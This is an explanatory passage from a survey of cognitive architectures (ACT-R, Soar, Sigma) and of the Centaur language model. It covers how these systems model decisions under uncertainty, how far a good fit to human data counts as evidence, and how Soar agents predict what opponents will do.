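Sigma came closer to human decision-making in a 2019 paper by Rosenbloom and Ustun, which built Temporal Motivation Theory into the architecture. This psychological theory explains, among other things, why people put off unpleasant work. In a simple form, it gives the pull of an action as

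utility = (expectancy × value) / (1 + sensitivity to delay × delay)

*Expectancy* is how likely the person thinks they are to succeed. Suppose finishing an essay is worth 100 to a student who is 80% confident of finishing it, and the student's sensitivity to delay is 1 per day. With 30 days until the deadline, the essay's utility is 80/31, or 2.6, so the student will choose an evening out that is certain, immediate and worth 10. The two utilities are equal when seven days remain, since 80/8 is 10, and after that the student starts to work.

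If people do choose in this way, a Sigma agent that uses the theory should make more human-like choices. But the evidence for the theory comes from research on human motivation and does not support the rest of Sigma. It is unclear whether anyone has fitted the Sigma version to people's choices. A useful test would check whether Sigma predicts anything about those choices that the equation alone does not.

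## How do they model decisions made under uncertainty?

In a decision under uncertainty, a person has to choose before knowing how things will turn out, and may have only the results of earlier choices to go on. An ACT-R model of such choices can learn the utility of competing rules, or it can store each result in declarative memory and judge an option by the results it retrieves.

### Learning which rule pays

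In 1964 Friedman and colleagues asked people to guess repeatedly which of two buttons would light up. In the condition that Anderson and colleagues modelled, one button lit up 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone who always guessed the first button would be right on 90% of trials. People often guess each button about as often as it lights up. This is called *probability matching*, and here it would make them right on only 82% of trials.

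The ACT-R model has one rule for each button. Both rules cost the same, so the costs cancel, and the choice formula becomes

probability of guessing button 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*P*₁ − *P*₂)*G*/*t*))

*P*₁ and *P*₂ are the estimated chances that each rule will succeed, *G* is the value of the goal and *t* is the noise. Each rule starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so the model begins by guessing at random. Suppose that after 12 trials it has guessed button 1 ten times, nine of them correctly, and button 2 twice without success. The estimates are then 10/12 and 1/4, and with *G*/*t* at 2.25 the model has a 79% chance of guessing button 1 next. After many more trials the estimates approach 0.9 and 0.1, the exponent approaches −0.8 × 2.25 = −1.8, and the probability of guessing button 1 approaches 1/(1 + e^(−1.8)), or 0.86.

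ACT-R's probability of choosing the better rule never reaches 1.0 because the noise in utility does not shrink as the model learns. Even with good estimates, noise gives the poorer rule the higher utility on about one trial in seven, so the model chooses the better rule with a probability of about 0.86. This figure depends on the 2004 definition of utility, which ACT-R has since replaced. The current equation should give roughly the same probability if a correct guess brings a reward and a wrong one brings nothing, since each rule's utility then approaches its average reward.

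Anderson and colleagues estimated only *G*/*t* from the data, but the model's choices depend heavily on it. At 2.25, the model would guess a 70% button on 71% of trials, which looks like probability matching, although the model has no rule for matching. In an older experiment by Myers, Reilly and Taub (1961), people won and lost chips worth half a cent each. *Instance-based Learning* (Lejarraga, Dutt and Gonzalez, 2010) reports that they ended up choosing a 90% light on 96% of trials and a 70% light on 80%. Setting *G*/*t* to 4 fits both results quite well, giving 96% and 83%, but Friedman's participants require a different value. Higher stakes might explain the difference, because they raise *G*, but a modeller would find it hard to set the number before seeing the choices.

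### Choosing by recalling past results

The second method is *instance-based learning*, which Cleotilde Gonzalez, Javier Lerch and Christian Lebiere proposed in 2003 for complicated tasks that change as people work on them. The model stores each experience as an *instance*, a memory of the situation, the choice and the result. To judge an option, it recalls what happened when it chose that option in similar situations and averages the results, giving more weight to those that come to mind more easily. This average is the *blended value*:

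*V* = Σ *pᵢxᵢ*

Here *xᵢ* is a result that the option has produced, and *pᵢ* is the probability of retrieving it from memory:

*pᵢ* = e^(*Aᵢ*/*h*) / Σ e^(*Aⱼ*/*h*)

*A* is the activation of each result, which depends on how often and how recently it occurred, and *h* is the activation noise multiplied by √2. The model chooses the option with the highest blended value. *SpeedyIBL* (2021), which presents a fast program for running such models, describes the blended value as an expected value whose probabilities come from memory.

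Suppose a risky option has paid 4, 4, 0 and 4 on trials 1 to 4, and the alternative is a sure 3. The decay rate is 0.5 and the noise is 0.25, so *h* is 0.354. Leaving out random variation in activation, the calculation on trial 5 is:

| Result | Trials ago | Sum of (trials ago)^(−0.5) | Activation | Probability of retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, 3 and 1 | 2.08 | 0.73 | 0.955 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.71 | −0.35 | 0.045 |

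The blended value is 0.955 × 4 + 0.045 × 0, or about 3.8. The plain average of the four payments is 3.0, the same as the sure option. A model that kept exact records would therefore value the two options equally, but this one chooses the risky option.

The model has nothing to recall at the start, so Lejarraga and colleagues give each option an imaginary result that is better than any real one, such as 30 in a choice between a sure 3 and a chance of 4. The high expectation makes the model try both options, and it soon fades because no real experience refreshes it.

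### Why rare results count for too little

In the example, the zero made up a quarter of the payments but received less than 5% of the weight. This is because activation is a logarithm, so e^(*A*/*h*) in the retrieval formula equals the sum in the table raised to the power 1/*h* (here 2.83). A result that has occurred three times as often as another of similar age therefore gets about 22 times the weight. A result that has occurred once in ten trials gets a weight of about 0.2% rather than 10%.

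This effect gets weaker as the noise increases, and above a noise level of about 0.7 it reverses. Rare results can still get too little weight if memory decays quickly. When Lejarraga and colleagues fitted their model to people's choices, the best-fitting values were a noise of 1.5 and a decay rate of 5, ten times ACT-R's usual rate. With those settings, the latest result dominates. The risky option has a blended value of 3.3 after payments of 4, 4, 0 and 4, but only 0.7 if the zero comes last. A rare result is seldom the latest one, so most of the time the model behaves almost as if it could not happen.

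Another, simpler cause is that a result with a 10% chance on each try has a 59% chance of not appearing in five tries, and a model cannot recall a result it has never experienced.

People also give rare events too little weight when they learn about their options from experience. Gonzalez and Dutt (2011) cite a study in which one option offered a small chance of winning $32. It paid more on average than the alternative, but only 20% to 24% of people who had learned from experience chose it. When people read a description of the odds instead, they give rare events too much weight, which helps explain why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

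Erev, Ert and colleagues (2010), in *A Choice Prediction Competition*, gave the same problems to different groups of students in Israel. One group read the odds. Another tried out both options for free before making a single choice. A third made 100 choices with real results and had to learn the odds as they went. Two of the 60 problems in their first study show how much this mattered:

| Gamble (payoffs in shekels) | Sure payoff | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | After free tries | Over 100 choices |
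|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of 16.5, otherwise 6.9 | 7.0 | 85% | 25% | 18% |
| 98% chance of 18.2, otherwise 6.9 | 18.1 | 10% | 75% | 59% |

On average, each gamble is worth almost exactly as much as the sure payoff. Most people who read about the rare prize chose the gamble, while most of those who had to discover the prize through experience did not. Each percentage comes from only 20 people, but the difference between description and experience appeared again in a second set of 60 problems with new participants.

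### Predicting choices on new problems

Those two sets of problems were the basis of three competitions, one for each way of learning about the options. Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and Alvin Roth published the results of the first set and challenged other researchers to predict the results of the second. Every entry was a fixed-parameter program that read the payoffs and odds of a new problem and predicted the proportion of people who would take the gamble. The organisers drew both sets of problems at random from the same range, to avoid favouring the special cases that psychologists like to study. They ran the second experiment before the deadline but did not look at the results until it had passed.

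The score was the mean squared distance (MSD) between the predicted and observed proportions. The organisers also translated it into the *equivalent number of observations* (ENO), which is the number of people an experimenter would have to test for their average choice to predict as well as the model does:

ENO = *S*² / (MSD − *S*²/20)

*S*² is the variance between participants, and *S*²/20 allows for chance variation in an average of 20 people. In the competition on repeated choices, *S*² was 0.0928. An MSD of 0.0075 therefore gives an ENO of about 32.

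That was the score of the winning entry, an ACT-R model by Terrence Stewart, Robert West and Lebiere:

| Model of repeated choices | MSD on new problems | ENO |
|---|---|---|
| Explorative sampler with recency (organisers' best example) | 0.0066 | 47.2 |
| ACT-R (winner) | 0.0075 | 32.5 |
| Two-stage sampler (runner-up) | 0.0084 | 24.7 |
| Basic reinforcement learning (organisers' example) | 0.0263 | 4.3 |

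The ACT-R model beat the seven other entries but did not beat the best of the example models that the organisers had published in advance. That example model usually recalls a handful of past results for each option, always including the latest, and picks the option with the better average. Erev and colleagues see both models as versions of the same idea, that people rely on a small set of past experiences.

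The ACT-R entry stored the person's previous two choices with each result, and recalled only results that had followed the same two choices. It used the standard decay rate of 0.5 and estimated only the noise and the retrieval threshold. Its developers reported that a version with ACT-R's default settings and no fitting would have made nearly the same predictions. The win is more impressive because so little in the model could be adjusted.

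No ACT-R model finished in the top three of the other two competitions. A regression formula won the one on described odds, and a mixture of four decision rules won the one on free tries. Models built for described odds predicted choices from experience very poorly, with an ENO below 3. Intuitive predictions were also poor, with a median ENO of 1.9 among 32 Harvard students who tried to predict the choices people would make after reading the odds.

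Lejarraga and colleagues later removed the retrieval threshold and the record of previous choices from the ACT-R model. They fitted the two remaining parameters, noise and decay, to the first set of problems. On the second set, the simpler model had a smaller error than the winning ACT-R model and did better on 34 of the 60 problems. But the competition results were already public, so this is weaker evidence than a prediction made before the deadline.

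They then used the same model, without changing either number, on two other kinds of task. In Myers and colleagues' experiment with the lights, its predictions correlated at 0.97 with people's choices across 27 problems, but they were too moderate. For example, it chose the 90% light on 84% of trials, while people chose it on 96%. A rival model called RELACS, which has four parameters, did slightly better. In the other task, the odds of one option gradually changed over 40 trials, and the instance-based model matched how people adjusted much more closely than the explorative sampler did. The main argument for instance-based learning is that the same model works across these tasks, whereas most models of choice have to be rebuilt for each new one.

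The next competition, in 2010, was about repeated market-entry games, in which a player's payoff depends on what the other players do. According to *Results of Games 1st choice prediction competition* (2010), 22 teams submitted 25 models, and four researchers from National Taiwan University won.

### The same choice in Soar and Sigma

Soar and Sigma can also learn to guess which button will light up. In Soar, reinforcement learning gives each guess a numeric preference. Under a common setting, Soar takes the best option 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. Once it had ranked the two buttons correctly, it would therefore guess the better one on 95% of trials, whether that button lit up 90% or 70% of the time. Myers's participants came close to this with the 90% light but not with the 70% one. Soar has another setting that uses the same kind of formula as ACT-R.

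Sigma gives each operator a number and, depending on a setting, selects either the operator with the highest number or one at random with probability proportional to its number. If those numbers were the learned chances of success, Sigma would choose the 90% button on every trial under the first setting and on 90% of trials under the second. Across the three architectures, models of this task can choose that button on anywhere from 86% to 100% of trials, and most of the difference comes from settings that the modeller chooses.

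Researchers have fitted very little of this to human data. Soar and Sigma could probably both imitate instance-based learning with some extra work. A Soar model would have to recall past results one by one and use rules to average them. A Sigma model would have to add up the messages from its episodic memory rather than take the maximum, which would give it something like a blended value.

### A language model trained on ten million choices

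Blending also resembles *attention*, a central operation in modern language models. Attention compares the current input with earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average. *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans* (2024) points out that blending does the same with memories and predates attention. Some researchers now combine the two. *AIBL* (2026), for example, keeps ACT-R's rule for how memories fade but uses a neural network to measure how similar two situations are.

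Centaur has no theory of memory. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, and trained it further on records of psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw and what they chose. They kept Llama's own parameters fixed and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number, which they trained to predict only people's responses, not the rest of the text.

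Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 existing cognitive and statistical models, each designed for a particular kind of task. The score is the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the response that the person actually made. They also tried experiments that were not in the training data:

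| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options where similar training tasks had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the person's actual response, while a score of 0.56 corresponds to 57%. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had one.

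The comparison favors Centaur in two ways. Before each prediction, Centaur reads everything the participant has done so far, so it can pick up that person's habits. The cognitive models used one set of parameters for everybody, which may account for part of the gap. The cognitive model's parameters also came from a task with two options and transferred badly to the task with three, where it scored 0.98, barely better than the 1.10 a model would score by guessing at random.

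The researchers also had Centaur complete whole sessions by itself, using its own earlier choices as input instead of a person's. In a task of choosing repeatedly between two slot machines, it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8, and explored the less familiar machine about as much as they did. In another test, Centaur's uncertainty about each choice, together with an allowance for differences between participants, explained 87% of the variation in people's response times, compared with 77% for the cognitive models.

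### What the critics dispute

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, tested Centaur on tasks where human limits are well known. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and could be prompted to give reaction times of 1 ms. Bowers concluded that nobody can trust Centaur outside its training data. ACT-R could not do either without changes to the architecture, since a single rule takes 50 ms. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) nevertheless call the Psych-101 collection a valuable resource.

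Another group took the four tasks where Centaur had matched people best and removed crucial task information from the text it is given. Centaur still generally predicted the recorded choices better than the cognitive models. A person who had not been told what to do could hardly behave like the original participants, so Centaur must get some of its accuracy from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported this work in 2026 and had received no reply from Centaur's developers by publication.

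Musslick and colleagues (2025) asked whether Centaur could stand in for human participants, which would require it to generate human-like behaviour from the beginning, not just predict the next choice in a real person's record. They found that Centaur predicted choices well but that the behaviour it generated differed systematically from people's. This conflicts with Binz and colleagues' simulations, but both groups could be right, since Centaur may simulate some tasks well and others badly.

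In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue against the idea that Centaur is a step towards a unified theory of the mind. They include Lebiere, Frank Ritter and Andrea Stocco, who all work on ACT-R and so have a stake in the debate. They argue that Centaur is becoming a unified model of behaviour without cognition. An architecture rules out some patterns of behaviour. For instance, no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to retrieve the longer they go unused, but Centaur's method would learn this pattern as readily as the real one if it appeared in the data.

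Binz and colleagues partly answer this objection. In a game where players had to predict what others would do, Centaur was right about human players 64% of the time but about an artificial player only 35% of the time, and people show a similar difference. So the trained model does lean towards human behaviour. But it learned this from its training data, and the objection is about what the method could have learned from different data.

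Orr and colleagues also point out that none of the 14 competing models came from a cognitive architecture. Centaur's results therefore do not show whether it predicts choices better than instance-based learning or any other ACT-R model. Someone could test this by running a two-parameter instance-based model on the gambling experiments in Psych-101. The comparison would be fairer if the instance-based model could also adjust its parameters to each participant, as Centaur in effect does.

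### What prediction leaves out

A change to the experiment shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose the risky option has paid 4, 4, 4 and then 0. With a decay rate of 0.5 and noise of 0.25, its blended value is 3.3. If the person now takes a break as long as 100 trials, all four memories become about equally old, the zero loses the advantage of being recent, and the value rises to 3.8. Instance-based learning therefore explains why a break after a bad result should make people more willing to take the same risk again. If that prediction fails, the theory of forgetting is the obvious place to look for the error. Centaur would also produce an answer if the text mentioned a break, but it contains no assumption about how a break affects memory. If its answer were wrong, the error could come from any of Llama's 70 billion parameters, the training data or the researchers' description of the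 break.

Orr and colleagues similarly point out that Centaur can print a reaction time only as the next piece of text, and that the number is unrelated to how long any step of its processing takes. The link between Centaur's uncertainty and people's response times is real and useful, but it does not explain why people take longer when they are uncertain. Centaur also stays fixed after training, so it can use new information in the text it reads but does not learn skills with practice as ACT-R and Soar do.

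Binz and colleagues present Centaur partly as a tool for finding explicit theories. In one example, people chose between two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its proposed explanation was that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break a tie. The researchers turned this into a formal model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the new model did not. In those cases, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised model, a short formula that can be read and tested, weighed both considerations and fit the data as well as Centaur did. It scored 71.7 and Centaur scored 72.5 on a measure where lower is better. The first version had scored 181.7.

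*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes a research cycle in which models like Centaur generate artificial data for an experiment and other programs build theories to explain the data. It says researchers must keep checking the simulator against people. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) tried such a cycle, using AI agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Centaur supplied 25 simulated participants for each experiment, and each made about 96 choices. The resulting theories were programs that could predict choices by themselves. They were tested on 50 simulated experiments and on ten experiments with real people that had not been used to build them, and they generalised to people. The human experiments are the important part of the test because a theory built only on Centaur's choices could end up explaining Centaur's mistakes.

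## What does a good fit to human data show?

Critics of cognitive architectures complain, much as Orr and colleagues do about Centaur, that the architectures could fit almost any pattern of behaviour. According to Anderson and Lebiere, ACT-R could compute anything an ordinary computer can if not for its noise and unreliable memory, and most systems of production rules have the same power. A modeller can therefore write rules for almost any behaviour, so when a model matches people, the match may be due to the rules rather than the architecture.

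In a 2003 commentary on ACT-R, the computer scientist Prasad Tadepalli argued that cognitive architectures are programming languages, and that an algorithm that works well is no evidence for the language it was written in. One target was Taatgen and Anderson's ACT-R model of how children learn the English past tense. Children who have been saying "went" often go through a stage of saying "goed". In the model, a general rule for adding "-ed" takes over fairly quickly, and then memories of the exceptions slowly gain enough activation to override it. Only common words get enough practice for this, so the model also explains why irregular verbs tend to be common. Tadepalli replied that any system learning from noisy examples needs more of them to learn an exception, so the explanation may have little to do with ACT-R.

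### What a fit leaves out

Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argued that psychologists were wrong to trust a theory more just because it closely fits the data. Readers also need to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how precise the data are, and whether other results were likely. Roberts and Pashler found no theory that was supported mainly by good fits and had led to demonstrable progress.

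ACT-R's equation for recognition time, *I* + *F*·e^(−*A*), illustrates the problem. Suppose people take 700 ms to recognise sentences with an activation of 1, and 600 ms for sentences with an activation of 2. Setting *I* to 542 ms and *F* to 430 ms reproduces both times exactly. But if the times had been 900 and 600 ms, setting *I* to 425 ms and *F* to 1,290 ms would have reproduced those too. With two free parameters and two measurements, the equation can fit almost any pair of times in which the second is shorter, so the perfect fit shows only that people were faster when activation was higher.

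A third group of sentences, with an activation of 3, makes the test much harder. Whatever the values of *I* and *F*, the second drop in time has to be 37% of the first, so after a fall from 700 to 600 ms, the next time must be 563 ms. If people take 563 ms, the match is evidence for the theory, provided that the measurement is precise. With a margin of error of 70 ms either way, the result would also be compatible with 500 ms, which a theory of equal steps predicts, and with 600 ms, which would mean no further gain. Even a precise match would not single out one theory, because nearly every theory of practice predicts shrinking gains and a result of roughly 560 ms would support many of them.

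ACT-R's fit to Pirolli and Anderson's sentence experiment does better than most on this test because it had to account for ten days of practice with two estimated parameters.

In 2015 Veksler, Myers and Gluck proposed measuring a model's flexibility by running it across the whole range of its parameters and calculating how much of the space of possible results it reaches. Evans, Howard and colleagues disputed the method in *Model flexibility analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit* (2017). One difficulty is that the score depends on which results the researcher counts as possible. For example, a model of how practice affects speed looks inflexible if the possible results include people getting slower every day, and much more flexible if they don't.

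### How modellers limit their own freedom

Anderson and Lebiere replied to Roberts and Pashler that an ACT-R modeller does not fit each experiment in isolation, because earlier work has already set the time for every step. Undergraduates in their classes were building models that predicted absolute response times without estimating any parameters. ACT-R also rules out some results. A model cannot take less than 100 ms to press a button in response to something it sees, and it cannot remember a long list of digits presented at one per second without first learning a large set of memory tricks. But modellers do not always keep to the usual parameter values. The instance-based model that best fitted people's repeated gambles needed a decay rate ten times the standard one.

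Even when a model's parameters are fixed, researchers can choose its rules. For the radar model, they addressed this by deriving the rules from the task's instructions, although they still chose how to word those instructions.

Requiring modelers to predict results before seeing them, as the competitions on repeated choices did, is a stronger safeguard. But someone has to withhold the data, which rarely happens when the same team runs the experiment and builds the model.

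Even a failed prediction seldom refutes an architecture, because a modeller can blame the rules or the measurements instead. The Psychonomic Society's *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, by Maria Robinson and colleagues, describes how a "protective belt" of extra assumptions affects the testing of psychological theories. If an experiment about alertness fails, for example, the measure of alertness may be at fault. Lakatos's test is whether such repairs lead to new discoveries. ACT-R's revised decay rate passes, because it was introduced to explain spaced practice and turned out to measure how fast an individual forgets. This way of judging is fair to an ambitious theory, but it takes a long time and gives little evidence about whether any particular model is right.

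### The Newell Test

Anderson and Lebiere also proposed judging a theory by how much of the mind it can cover. Newell had complained that psychologists fitted theories of short-term memory to experiments without asking whether a person with such a memory could function. A theory that implies people cannot follow a story is wrong, even if it predicts a recall curve correctly.

Their *Newell Test* has twelve criteria. Nine concern what a mind must be able to do, and the last three concern how it came to do it and what it runs on. They graded ACT-R alongside *classical connectionism*, the family of simple neural networks that became popular in the 1980s:

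| Criterion | What a theory has to show | ACT-R | Connectionism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | It can compute almost anything, with breakdowns | Better | Mixed |
| Real-time performance | It can respond as fast as people | Best | Worse |
| Adaptive behaviour | Its behaviour would be useful in the real world | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | It still works as its knowledge grows | Mixed | Worse |
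| Dynamic behaviour | It copes with an unpredictable environment | Better | Mixed |
| Knowledge integration | It can make everyday inferences and analogies | Mixed | Worse |
| Natural language | It could take a reading test | Worse | Better |
| Consciousness | It explains phenomena such as subliminal perception | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | It covers the main kinds of human learning | Better | Better |
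| Development | It explains how children's abilities change | Worse | Better |
| Evolution | It fits what is known of evolution and other species | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Its parts correspond to parts of the brain | Worse | Best |

Each grade rates a theory on one criterion relative to its performance on the others. Every theory gets one "best", four "betters", two "mixeds", four "worses" and one "worst", so the table cannot show whether ACT-R or connectionism is better. Anderson and Lebiere first gave letter grades to ACT-R alone. Reviewers persuaded them to add a rival theory, and they decided it made no sense to grade their own theory competitively against another.

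They acknowledged that ACT-R had no models of deductive reasoning, and they did not know whether it could process language at human speed. No ACT-R model had nearly as much knowledge as a person. One researcher had put more than 400,000 chunks from a dictionary-like database into the system but had not finished analysing its performance. ACT-R's grade for the brain is now out of date, since much of the scanning work on its modules came later.

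The journal published the proposal with replies from other researchers. Paul Verschure, who builds robots, graded his own architecture "best" on three criteria, although the scheme allows only one "best" grade. Taatgen, who works on ACT-R, made the more serious objection that a theory gets credit under the test for what it can explain and very little for what it excludes. He thought that excluding false models was at least as important. ACT-R, for example, could not learn a language in which common verbs are regular and rare ones irregular. This is the kind of prediction that Roberts and Pashler asked for, although Tadepalli's objection still applies if other learning systems make it too.

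### Four architectures and one control room

In 1992 Vere, commenting on Newell's book, suggested a "Cognitive Decathlon", in which all-round systems would compete with each other without having to beat specialised models at each event. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's Agent-Based Modeling and Behavior Representation (AMBR) project came closest to this. The Air Force wanted more realistic simulated people for its war games.

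Gluck and Pew (2005), in *Modeling Human Behavior With Integrated Cognitive Architectures*, describe how it worked. A research company, BBN Technologies, designed the tasks, tested the human participants and acted as moderator. Four teams then built models of the same tasks:

| Architecture | Team |
|---|---|
| ACT-R | Carnegie Mellon University |
| EPIC-Soar, which joins Soar to EPIC's eyes and hands | George Mason University and Soar Technology |
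| COGNET/iGEN | CHI Systems |
| D-COG | A division of the Air Force laboratory |

Comparisons of this kind are rare. An earlier US Navy project planned to finish with one, but its funding ran out first. In a well-known comparison of working-memory theories from the 1990s, each team chose its own task.

The first AMBR experiment tested multitasking by having people and models act as air traffic controllers in a simplified simulation. Gluck and Young (2001), in *The AMBR Model Comparison Project*, report that all four models approximated the trends and averages in the human data but handled multitasking in different ways. The data therefore could not show which of these ways people use.

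A later experiment added a learning problem, which Gluck and Pew, in their own summary of *The AMBR Model Comparison Project*, outline. Pilots asked to change altitude, and the controller had to learn from feedback which requests to accept. The answer depended on the aircraft's size, its remaining fuel and the turbulence, each with two possible values, which makes eight kinds of request. The moderators used three versions of the problem from a classic 1961 study:

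- In the easiest, one property decides the answer. The controller might accept every small aircraft and reject every large one.
- In the middle version, one property decides it with some exceptions. One kind of small aircraft gets a rejection, for instance, and one kind of large aircraft gets an acceptance.
- In the hardest, no simple rule works, and changing any one property reverses the answer. Most people would have to memorise all eight cases.

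The controller also had to hand aircraft over to neighbouring controllers, with 0, 12 or 16 handovers in each ten-minute session. That gave nine conditions, with ten people in each. After an hour of training, each participant did eight sessions. The moderators compared errors, response times and workload ratings. The models also had to produce workload ratings, so each team had to decide how to turn its model's activity into a rating.

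The teams had the human learning data while they were building their models, so the moderators expected close fits. To check whether the models' predictions generalised, the moderators added a transfer test, for which the teams did not see the human results in advance. Such a test can separate models that learn at the same speed but store different things. For example, a model that stores a rule and a few exceptions may have the same learning curve as one that stores every case it has seen, but their predictions can differ when the situation changes.

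Several features of the project made it hard to rank the architectures. Group averages leave out much of what each person did. Argus Prime, a model of a simulated radar operator from the same period, matched people's overall performance well but missed many of the finer details. The teams also chose their own strategies, some of which were older than the project. The EPIC-Soar team took its category learning from an existing Soar program called symbolic concept acquisition, so its results tested that program as much as Soar. The sponsors wanted to improve all four architectures and share the data, rather than eliminate any of them.

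### Letting language models write the rules

One of the four teams later wrote, in *Distributed Cognition (DCOG)* (Eggleston and McCreight, 2006), that the leading architectures needed "substantial hand crafting" for each application and became brittle in unfamiliar situations. The team was arguing for its own alternative, but few modellers would deny that the hand crafting is needed.

Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, tried giving some of this work to a language model. They wrote a small counting model in each architecture and asked ChatGPT to translate it into the other, six times in each direction. Experts pointed out the mistakes, and ChatGPT tried again:

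| | ACT-R to Soar | Soar to ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Initial syntax errors | 67% | 72% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Working after two rounds of correction | 100% | 100% |

The averages are consistent with the last row only if they include the first draft. The 72% cannot be a share of six attempts, so it must be a share of something else, perhaps individual rules. The ChatGPT versions were 3.5 and 4o, which are now several generations old, so the finding about syntax errors is probably the least likely to hold for newer versions.

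ACT-R has no substates, so translating the Soar model meant turning its control steps into explicit ACT-R rules. In the other direction, an ACT-R rule that tests several buffers at once often had to become a sequence of Soar operators. Each extra rule or operator can add a cycle. The experts checked that a translated model ran, kept the logic of the task and counted correctly, but they did not compare it with people or check how long it took. Two models that passed as equivalent could therefore predict different response times.

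NL2GenSym, the system that wrote Soar rules for water-jug puzzles, also used no human data. Yuan and colleagues judged its rules by whether they solved the puzzle and in how few decision cycles. The language models could consult a library of Soar documentation and example rules, which already included several ways of solving the puzzle. The system added its own best rules to this library as it ran, so it kept whatever was most efficient. That is sensible for building agents, but people who are new to a puzzle make wasted moves, so more efficient rules would probably behave less like them.

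If the same loop used distance from human data instead of the number of cycles as its measure, it would fit models automatically. It might try a thousand sets of rules and keep the closest match. The published model could have only two parameters and look tightly constrained, but a reader could not tell how much fitting had gone into the choice of rules.

It could also reduce that freedom if a team chose the language model and the prompt in advance, supplied only the instructions that participants read, and kept the first set of rules that ran. Using the same procedure for ACT-R and Soar would be fairer than comparing models built by teams with different skills and strategies. The ACT-R system that uses a language model only to turn written instructions into chunks already takes a similar approach.

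A language model's training data may also describe the experiment. Counting is one of the first exercises in ACT-R's tutorial, so ChatGPT had probably been trained on a model of it before anyone asked for a translation. Textbooks report the results of famous experiments, so a language model could write rules that reproduce those results without anyone intending it. The safest test would use an experiment nobody had run when the language model was trained.

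## How do they model what other people think?

Unlike the odds in a gamble, another person's actions depend on their beliefs, which may be false. Psychologists call the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants or intends *theory of mind*, and they often test it with a short story.

Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, use a story about a brother and sister. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and goes out. Ayla, who got none, moves it to the toy box. Murat passes the window and sees her do it, but she does not notice him. Later, while both children are away, their mother moves the chocolate to the TV stand.

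| Question | Correct answer | Level of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the chocolate? | TV stand | Zero-order: the real situation |
| Where will Murat look for it? | Toy box | First-order: what Murat believes |
| Where does Ayla think Murat will look? | Drawer | Second-order: what Ayla believes about Murat's belief |

Children start to answer first-order questions correctly at about four, and second-order ones one to three years later. The mother's visit makes their mistakes easier to interpret, because without it "toy box" would be both the real location and the place Murat believes in, and a wrong answer would not show which one the child meant.

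### Soar: the opponent's situation in a substate

Soar agents already use substates to imagine the results of their own moves, and they can use them to imagine someone else's. Laird's *It Knows What You’re Going To Do* (2001) describes a Soar agent that does this in Quake II, a game in which players hunt each other through rooms and corridors and collect weapons and health on the way. In the paper's main example, the agent works as follows:

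1. The agent sees an enemy far away who is facing in another direction. Rules propose an operator called "predict enemy". At close range they would propose attacking.
2. Soar creates a substate for this operator. Rules fill it with what the enemy's working memory might contain, which is the enemy's position, health, armour and weapon, plus the agent's own map of the building.
3. The agent's ordinary tactics now match this imagined situation. There is a useful item in the room to the north, so the rules select "collect items" on the enemy's behalf.
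4. Other rules simulate the enemy's moves from room to room. The enemy goes down the corridor, picks up the item, finds no other exit and comes back.
5. After each move, the agent compares how far it and the enemy would each have to go to reach the predicted place. It is already in the room to which the enemy will return, so it stops predicting and waits beside the door.

The agent abandons the prediction if the enemy would have several equally good options at some point. Prediction added only 34 rules to the agent's existing 715 because it mostly reused the agent's tactics.

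A long prediction can take a few seconds, and by then the enemy may have moved. Chunking solves this by storing the result as a rule. One learned rule predicts that the enemy will go to room 3 through door 7 if it has full health, carries a weak gun and is in room 11, and the agent is at a distance of two from room 3. This version of the Quake agent did learn, unlike the one that Ustun and colleagues mention.

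The paper does not test whether human players go where the agent expects. In *A Cognitive Model of Theory of Mind* (2010), Hiatt and Trafton knew of no comparison between this agent's predictions and human data. Laird and Duchi studied what makes a Quake agent seem human in *Creating Human-like Synthetic Characters with Multiple Skill Levels*, but they varied its decision time, aggressiveness, number of tactics and aim, not its ability to anticipate.

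The simulated fighter pilots of TacAir-Soar used a similar method in the 1990s, and they had to keep it running throughout a fight. Tambe and Rosenbloom's *RESC* (1995) describes a pilot that maintains two sets of operators, one for its own actions and one for its opponent's. The pilot uses the opponent's operators only to predict manoeuvres, which it compares with what its radar shows.

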